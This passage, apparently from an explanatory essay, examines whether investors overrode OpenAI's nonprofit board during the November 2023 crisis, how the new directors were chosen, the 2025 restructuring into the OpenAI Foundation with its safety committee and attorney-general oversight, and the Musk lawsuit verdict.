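The Information reported that the tender offer was back on within days of Altman's return, at the same valuation. Employees who had signed to protect their money therefore got what they wanted, though the sale slipped into 2024, a delay Gulf News attributed to the dismissal.

### "The money won"

Several writers quickly concluded that investors had overridden the nonprofit. Ed Zitron, a technology writer, argued this most angrily in Scientific American's *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*. He wrote that "a nonprofit was defanged by a conspiracy of extremely rich people" who disliked its choice of personnel. His evidence included Microsoft's new observer seat and the new directors, whom he saw as businessmen replacing idealists. He expected the board to answer to Altman from then on,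 and Altman to answer to the investors who had restored him.

New York magazine's *OpenAI was never going to save us from the robot apocalypse* (2023) blamed the structure more than the people, concluding that "OpenAI's board fought the money, and the money won." It argued that if a company needs many billions of dollars to do its basic work, whoever provides the money will have more real authority than a board with only legal authority. It added that the board would have failed even if it had won this fight, because competitors would have moved faster, and that only governments could control the pace of AI.

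The legal scholar Katharina Pistor, writing in Project Syndicate (*In AI, Capital Wins Again*), described the episode as part of a longer history in which investors usually win when there are competing plans for an invention.

Aspan (2023), in *The OpenAI meltdown shows that when nonprofits and for-profits clash*, quoted a simpler argument from Bloomberg's Matt Levine. The directors could keep control of OpenAI's legal entities for as long as they liked, but there was little point if all the employees had left for Microsoft. This is the most persuasive of the four arguments because it does not depend on anyone's motives, and it would hold even if every employee had signed the letter out of affection for Altman.

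Zitron's version depends on the investors having acted together, and to some extent they did. Fortune reported that by Sunday, Microsoft, Thrive, Tiger Global and others were working to reinstate Altman and replace the board, and that their candidates for director included Bret Taylor. But the investors had no power to remove anyone, so they needed the staff, who had their own reasons for acting.

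Some employees, including Pachocki, had resigned before there was any offer to accept. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman that they would quit as well. The directors also gave employees little reason to side with them. On Saturday Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that Albergotti published that the dismissal had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices, and called it a "breakdown in communication". An employee who believed Lightcap and had heard nothing more specific from the board could reasonably decide that the directors were putting the company at risk over very little. The signatories called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI", according to Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten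 to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*.

Loyalty and money are hard to separate because so many of Altman's supporters also owned units. A full explanation from the directors might have divided the staff and shown how many would support the charity at their own expense. The directors never gave one, so that number is unknown.

### The terms of Altman's return

Texts between Altman and Microsoft's executives on 21 November show how they chose the new board. Altman asked about possible directors, and Scott gave Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, a "strong strong no". Nadella objected to her and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. He testified that both had ties to companies that compete with Microsoft in AI, GeekWire reported. Neither joined the board. Nadella suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, who later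 became a director. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of Nadella's suggestions had a background in safety, Nadella replied that he had not thought safety was the problem.

Microsoft did not get everything it wanted. Its president, Brad Smith, thought Larry Summers was "so mercurial" that appointing him was too risky. Altman replied, "it's bullshit but i want to save this," and asked whether Microsoft could accept it, and Summers joined the board. Altman also accepted an inquiry into his conduct and a board that included D'Angelo but not himself. An outright victory for the investors would probably have included none of these terms.

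Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored Microsoft's views. Taylor testified that the outgoing directors had formally appointed their successors. Both statements may be accurate, but Microsoft, the largest investor, had helped screen the charity's directors, partly to keep out people with ties to its competitors. OpenAI's structure was supposed to prevent that kind of influence.

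### Does the charity still control OpenAI?

The charity's legal powers did not change in November 2023, so the claim that nonprofit control ended that month is too strong. In December 2024, under the directors who had replaced Toner and McCauley, OpenAI proposed that the charity give up most of those powers. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the charity would become a minority shareholder that funded work in health care, education and science.

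In May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to separate the company from the nonprofit board. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, had been examining the plan. They negotiated a different arrangement before allowing the restructuring that October.

Investors also strongly influenced this process. A financing round led by the Japanese company SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing the restructuring by the end of 2025, and OpenAI could not restructure without Microsoft's approval. When the restructuring closed, Microsoft owned 27% of the new corporation and the charity, now named the OpenAI Foundation, owned 26%. Luciano-Adams reported the same percentages in May 2026, when OpenAI was valued at $852 billion and preparing a public offering that could reduce both stakes.

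Control of the corporation depends little on those percentages, because the Foundation has a special class of shares that lets it appoint and dismiss the corporation's directors. Other shareholders can dismiss a director only if two-thirds of them agree. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who founded Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and campaigned against the original plan, explained these terms in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast interview recorded in November 2025. He thought the most important term was that the corporation's charter now puts the mission ahead of profit on safety and security. The charter doesn't do this for other matters, whereas the old board had authority over everything the company did.

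The Foundation oversees safety through its Safety and Security Committee, which can require OpenAI to reduce a risk before releasing a model or halt the release altogether. In late 2025 the committee's four members included D'Angelo. The attorneys general also kept some power. They or their staff meet the Foundation's board twice a year and senior employees four times a year. OpenAI must give them 21 days' notice of changes that could weaken their oversight, and they can sue if it breaks the agreement.

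The charity's biggest loss was its board's power to end Microsoft's access to new technology by declaring that OpenAI had reached AGI. An independent panel must now confirm any such declaration, and Microsoft keeps its rights until 2032 whatever the panel decides. Whitmer called this a "poignant loss" for the public.

The restructuring also removed the cap on Microsoft's returns, though the cap had never been very tight. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote in 2019 that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies. By January 2023 Microsoft was projecting a return of $92 billion on its $13 billion, and GeekWire reported that this figure was due to rise by 20% a year from 2025. The charity exchanged its distant claim on any profits above the investors' caps for about a quarter of the company.

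Whitmer thought the deal was clearly better than the December 2024 plan, but found it harder to call it a great deal compared with the structure it replaced. He said it was "just a bad deal compared to what OpenAI should have been." He also worried that four part-time volunteers without their own staff would struggle to block a product worth billions.

Musk's lawyers were harsher. Marc Toberoff pointed out that all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the corporation's board, and asked which body controlled the other. In his closing argument, Steven Molo told the jury that the Foundation was in charge in name only and had hired its first employees a month before the trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. Both lawyers were paid to make OpenAI look bad, but Nadella, a witness on the other side, acknowledged that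 he knew of no full-time staff at the nonprofit before March 2026.

Whitmer's assessment is more convincing as an account of the charity's legal powers, which are considerable. The lawyers question whether anyone will use those powers, and the events of 2023 are a good reason to share their doubts. If the committee blocked an important model, employees and investors would again have a lot of money at stake. But two attorneys general could go to court to enforce the agreement, an advantage that Toner and her colleagues lacked. State officials have already stopped OpenAI once from sidelining the charity, which partly supports New York magazine's view that controlling AI companies is a job for governments.

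### Why the verdict does not settle it

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, accusing them of abandoning the charitable mission he had helped to fund, and accused Microsoft of helping them. On 18 May 2026 the jury found for the defendants because Musk had waited too long to sue, so it did not have to decide whether his claims were true. Such time limits depend on when the plaintiff knew, or should have known, about the alleged wrong, and Musk had publicly complained as early as September 2020 that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

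OpenAI therefore won the case without a finding on whether it had kept its promises. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that Musk said he planned to appeal. Even a verdict on the substance would have answered only part of the question, because the case was about whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the purpose of Musk's donations. The jury did not have to decide why 700 people signed a letter, or whether the directors could have refused them.
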